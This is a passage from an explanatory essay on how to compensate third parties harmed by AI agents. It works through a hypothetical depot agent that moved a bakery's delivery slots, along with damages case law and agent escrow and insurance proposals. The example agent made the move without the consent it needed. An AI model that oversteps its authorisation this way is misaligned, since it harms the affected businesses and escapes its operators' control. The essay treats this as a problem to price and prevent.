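| Agent's offer, £4,000 | £15,600 too little | £16,000 too little | £18,000 too little |
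| Middle estimate, £20,000 | £400 too much | Exact | £2,000 too little |
| Top of the range, £22,000 | £2,400 too much | £2,000 too much | Exact |

The depot company could also pay £19,600 now and up to £2,400 later, once the bakery has had its 5:00 slots back for a few months. If the bakery's profit then returned to £6,000 a week while the other bakeries stayed at £4,750, the highest estimate would look more plausible. But some cafés may never come back, and the later profit would then understate the baseline. The agent would still be assigning the slots, and the bakery could put off bills to make its profit in those months look higher. Another £3,000 audit would cost more than the £2,400 it could correct. Later corrections make more sense for losses that are large or still growing.

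### Right on average, or nobody worse off

The true loss could also lie outside the range, because all three totals rely on the same few weeks of accounts. Suppose the middle estimate has a typical error of £3,000, equal to a mistake of £250 a week over 12 weeks. If the possible losses follow a bell curve around £20,000, a company that paid £20,000 on each of many such claims would pay about the right total. But about half of the injured parties would receive too little, by an average of roughly £2,400.

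A rule that nobody may end up worse off needs a higher payment, because one person's overpayment doesn't make up for another's shortfall. If $\mu$ is the average loss and $\sigma$ the typical error, the payment has to be

$$P = \mu + z\sigma,$$

where $z$ depends on how many injured parties the rule must protect. For 95% of them, $z$ is about 1.64 and the payment is about £24,900. For 99%, it is about £27,000. No payment would cover every possible loss on a bell curve, so anyone who promises to leave nobody worse off has to decide how small a risk to ignore. Over a thousand similar claims, protecting 95% of the injured parties would cost about £4.9 million more than being right on average.

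If the aim is only to make operators careful, a payment that is right on average can be enough. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that greater accuracy can't change how people behave if, when they choose their precautions, they don't know how much harm they might cause. *Information and the aim of adjudication* makes the same point about people who have only a rough sense of the average harm. Suppose that half of the depot's tenants would lose £1,000 from a move and half would lose £3,000, and the company can't tell which. It expects to pay £2,000 per move whether it owes each tenant's actual loss or the average.

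That argument is weaker for AI agents, which can often look up whom they would hurt most. If the depot's agent could read the tenants' order histories, a flat £2,000 charge would give it no extra reason to spare the tenants who would lose £3,000. Charging the actual loss would give it that reason. Kaplow and Shavell note that accurate damages also encourage people to find out about risks before they act.

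### Weighting the possible outcomes

Economists usually deal with uncertain outcomes by calculating an expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a harmful act prevents a company from bringing a drug to market. The drug had a 90% chance of approval, which would have brought a profit of $2 billion, and a 10% chance of rejection, which would have meant a loss of $1 billion. The expected value is

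$$0.9 \times \$2\text{ billion} - 0.1 \times \$1\text{ billion} = \$1.7\text{ billion}.$$

Courts have traditionally treated a likely outcome as certain, which would give the company $2 billion, or $300 million too much. If the chance of approval were only 40%, a court might find the profit too speculative and award nothing, even though the expected value would still be $200 million.

All-or-nothing awards would benefit an operator whose agent mostly destroys small chances. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost ten bakeries a 40% chance each of winning a hotel contract worth £5,000. On average, four of them would have won, so the total loss is £20,000, but a court that required a better-than-even chance would award nothing. Paying each bakery its expected loss of £2,000 produces the right total, although each would actually have gained either £5,000 or nothing.

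The accountant can weight the three estimates in the same way. The £22,000 estimate doesn't account for the fall in trade at the other bakeries, so it deserves a low weight, perhaps 10%, with 45% for each of the others. The weighted average is £20,020. The weights are a matter of judgement, but they make little difference here, since raising the weight on £22,000 to 30% adds only £440.

### Who bears the uncertainty

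US courts have long held that a wrongdoer can't avoid paying just because its own act made the loss hard to measure. In *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931), three companies had cut their prices, eventually below the cost of production, to drive out a new competitor. A jury awarded the newcomer $65,000, but an appeals court rejected the award as guesswork, partly because it saw no good evidence that prices would otherwise have been higher. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that uncertainty about whether the newcomer had suffered any loss could defeat the claim, but that an approximate amount was enough if it could be reasonably inferred from the evidence.

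The court applied this to a Chicago cinema in *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946). Film distributors and rival cinemas had conspired to make the Jackson Park Theatre wait for new films. Its owners offered two estimates of their loss over five years:

- A comparable cinema that received films a week earlier had earned about $116,000 more.
- The Jackson Park's own receipts, after film costs, had fallen by about $126,000 compared with earlier years.

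The jury awarded $120,000, which the trial court tripled as competition law required. Neither comparison showed what the cinema would have earned in a free market, because the unlawful system had affected both the rival's earnings and the earlier years. The Supreme Court accepted the award anyway, since the defendants had prevented any better proof. It reasoned that a wrongdoer might otherwise have to pay less by doing more damage.

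But the court also held that a jury may not rely on "speculation or guesswork", even when the defendant is to blame for the missing evidence. Justice Frankfurter dissented because he thought nobody had shown that the cinema would have earned more in a free market. If he was right, it was uncertain whether the cinema had lost anything, not just how much.

Allen and colleagues say the general US rule requires proof of damages with reasonable certainty, though not mathematical precision. They warn that a strict reading can leave someone with nothing even when a large loss is likely.

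In the depot example, the order book shows that the bakery lost café orders because of the late deliveries. Only the amount is uncertain, so the company can't object that nobody observed the profit the bakery would have made without the move. The Supreme Court allowed juries to infer a loss from falling profits when nobody had shown that the fall had other causes, but here the general fall in trade explains part of it, so the bakery isn't entitled to the highest figure, £22,000. The evidence can't show whether to adjust for the fall in trade in pounds or in proportion, so it seems fair to give the bakery the benefit of the doubt and choose £20,000 over £19,600.

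### The case against paying generously

Requiring an operator to pay more than the loss can stop it from doing useful things. Suppose a new agreement let the depot company move the bakery's slot in return for compensation. A move that saved the company £1,900 a week and cost the bakery £1,700 would leave them £200 better off in total. If the company had to pay £2,100 to be safe, it would not make the move.

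An exception applies to harm that often goes unpunished. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award more than the loss only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If only one tenant in four noticed a low offer and challenged it, the company would have to pay that tenant four times the loss to bear the full cost of its agent's conduct. Calandrillo (2012) agrees that such awards shouldn't depend on whether the conduct was outrageous, and warns that enormous awards for morally offensive conduct can deter too much and raise prices. Any such penalty should be separate from the baseline, so that nobody has to inflate the bakery's estimated earnings to £24,000 a week.

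Generous rules also invite inflated claims. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a settlement compensated businesses by formula. The Fifth Circuit (2020), a US appeals court, explains that claimants chose the pre-spill benchmark period used in the formula. BP complained that it was paying for fictitious losses, especially to businesses that recorded income when the cash arrived. For example, a builder paid for one job in June and for the next in January could appear to have lost a summer's income. BP had an interest in lower payments, but *BP's Fight to Stop the Payment of 'Fictitious' Claims* reports that in October 2013 the same court found that a lower court had dismissed the argument about cash records too quickly.

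An injured party that expects full payment whatever happens also has less reason to limit its loss. The law therefore excludes losses that the party could reasonably have avoided. In another example from Allen and colleagues, a fire closes an insurance company's offices, and the company claims $10 million, including for customers who left for good. The defendant points out that temporary offices would have cost $350,000, and argues that the company would have rented them if it had expected to lose more than that. The company can reply that moving would not have kept most of those customers. The bakery's accountant similarly asks whether the bakery tried to hire a courier, and finds that it called two, but neither had a van free early enough.

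### Ways to avoid the calculation

The parties can agree on a sum in advance, which lawyers call liquidated damages. If the depot's contract had set £1,000 for each week without the 5:00 slots, the company would have owed £12,000 for the 12 weeks, without needing an accountant to work out the loss. But the agreed sum can turn out to be badly wrong. Allen and colleagues imagine a scrap iron supplier that breaks its contract after prices have risen and pays only the agreed sum, a small fraction of the buyer's loss. US courts may refuse to enforce a sum that bears no reasonable relation to the damages, but they generally judge this as of the date of the contract, when the sum may have looked fair. A low sum can also make it profitable to break the agreement. If another tenant would pay £1,200 a week for the bakery's slots, an agent that maximises revenue would sell them and pay the £1,000.

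Fixed payouts, such as those in verifiable agent insurance, require proof only that the agent broke a rule. Some statutes, such as those on copyright, similarly set an amount for each violation. Fixed amounts are quick to settle and hard to manipulate through the baseline, but a kiosk that lost £200 would receive as much as a bakery that lost £20,000.

Sometimes the operator can restore what was lost. A good backup nearly undoes the deletion of a database, whatever the data were worth. Returning the bakery's slots stops further losses but doesn't replace 12 weeks of profit. Repairs can also cost more than the loss. In one of the guide's examples, a builder finds that a contractor used cheaper materials than promised. Replacing them would cost $100,000, but the builder sells the house at a discount of only $50,000.

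The party that would be harmed can also name its price before the agent acts. If the bakery asked for £1,900 a week and the move was worth only £1,000 to the depot company, the move would not happen, and no outsider would have to estimate a baseline. But asking takes time, and a tenant that knows the company has no alternative may demand far more than it would lose. The bakery may also misjudge its own loss. This method doesn't work for accidents, because nobody can ask for consent to them beforehand.

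### Escrow, collateral and insurance for agents

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues propose in *Quantifying Trust*, is meant to make sure that money is available if an agent fails. It works as follows:

1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that fixes the task, the fee, the deadlines and what counts as success.
2. The user puts the fee in escrow. The provider receives it only if an evaluator finds that the agent did the job.
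3. If the agent has to handle the user's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter may offer to insure it. The underwriter quotes a premium for the user and decides how much collateral the provider must deposit.
4. If the user rejects the premium or the provider refuses to deposit the collateral, the job can continue only if the user accepts the whole risk.
5. If a covered failure occurs, the provider can lose its collateral, and the underwriter pays the user's loss up to the policy limit.

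In their example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium 20 cents and the collateral $1. The loss is easy to measure because it is mostly the part of the $10 that went missing. The standard deliberately lets its users decide how to measure other losses. The bakery's claim would therefore involve the same dispute over £4,000 and £20,000, and the bakery might have no right to claim at all, since it did not hire the agent.

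Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. They assumed that a failure cost the user the whole sum at stake, so the simulation did not test how to measure a loss. When premiums equalled the expected payouts, users' losses fell by 61%. When premiums were twice as high, fewer users bought cover and losses fell by only 24%. Neither figure subtracts the premiums users paid, so their net gains were smaller.

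At the lower premium, the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. It should have broken even on average, so this may have been bad luck, but it had no margin to absorb a run of failures. Users' losses fell most, by as much as 91%, when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk and charged too little. In the most extreme case, it missed every risky job and ended more than $67,000 in debt. Without other funds, an underwriter in that position could not pay injured users what it had promised.

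Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way to set such premiums from the agent's trace, the record of its actions. Their method scores each action, mainly by whether anyone could reverse it, and combines the scores with what the customer has at risk. The expected claim is

$$L = p\,v\,(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\max(S-D,\,0),\,C\}\big],$$

where $p$ is the chance of a claim, $v$ is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, $\rho$ is the share the customer bears, $S$ is the size of the loss, $D$ is the deductible and $C$ is the limit. Take a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss, with $v$ at 0.8, no customer share, a $5,000 deductible and a $30,000 limit. The loss above the deductible is $45,000, the limit reduces it to $30,000, and the expected claim is $480.

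On simulated customers, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with about $17,700 when everyone was charged the same price. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. Xu and colleagues also report that an expert audit left 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged. But the losses came from the paper's own rules, not from settled insurance claims, so these results provide little evidence about whether the dollar amounts are right.

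Xu and colleagues also used the traces to decide when to intervene before an action took effect, because better prices didn't prevent any harm. On records of 1,000 real coding tasks, this reduced the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%. It required reviewing 18.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection. They limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because an insurer can't compare the records of an agent that might do anything.

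The depot's agent has such a role, so an insurer could perhaps price its slot changes this way. The insurer would still need an estimate of $S$, which here is what the bakery would have earned with its slots. A review before the agent acted would probably have helped the bakery more than an accurate premium, since a reviewer who read the agreement would have seen that the agent needed consent.

The accountant sets the payment at £20,000, with £6,000 for the late departures and £14,000 for the weeks after the move. The depot company pays it, because hiring its own expert to argue for the proportional estimate would cost about £3,000 to save £400.
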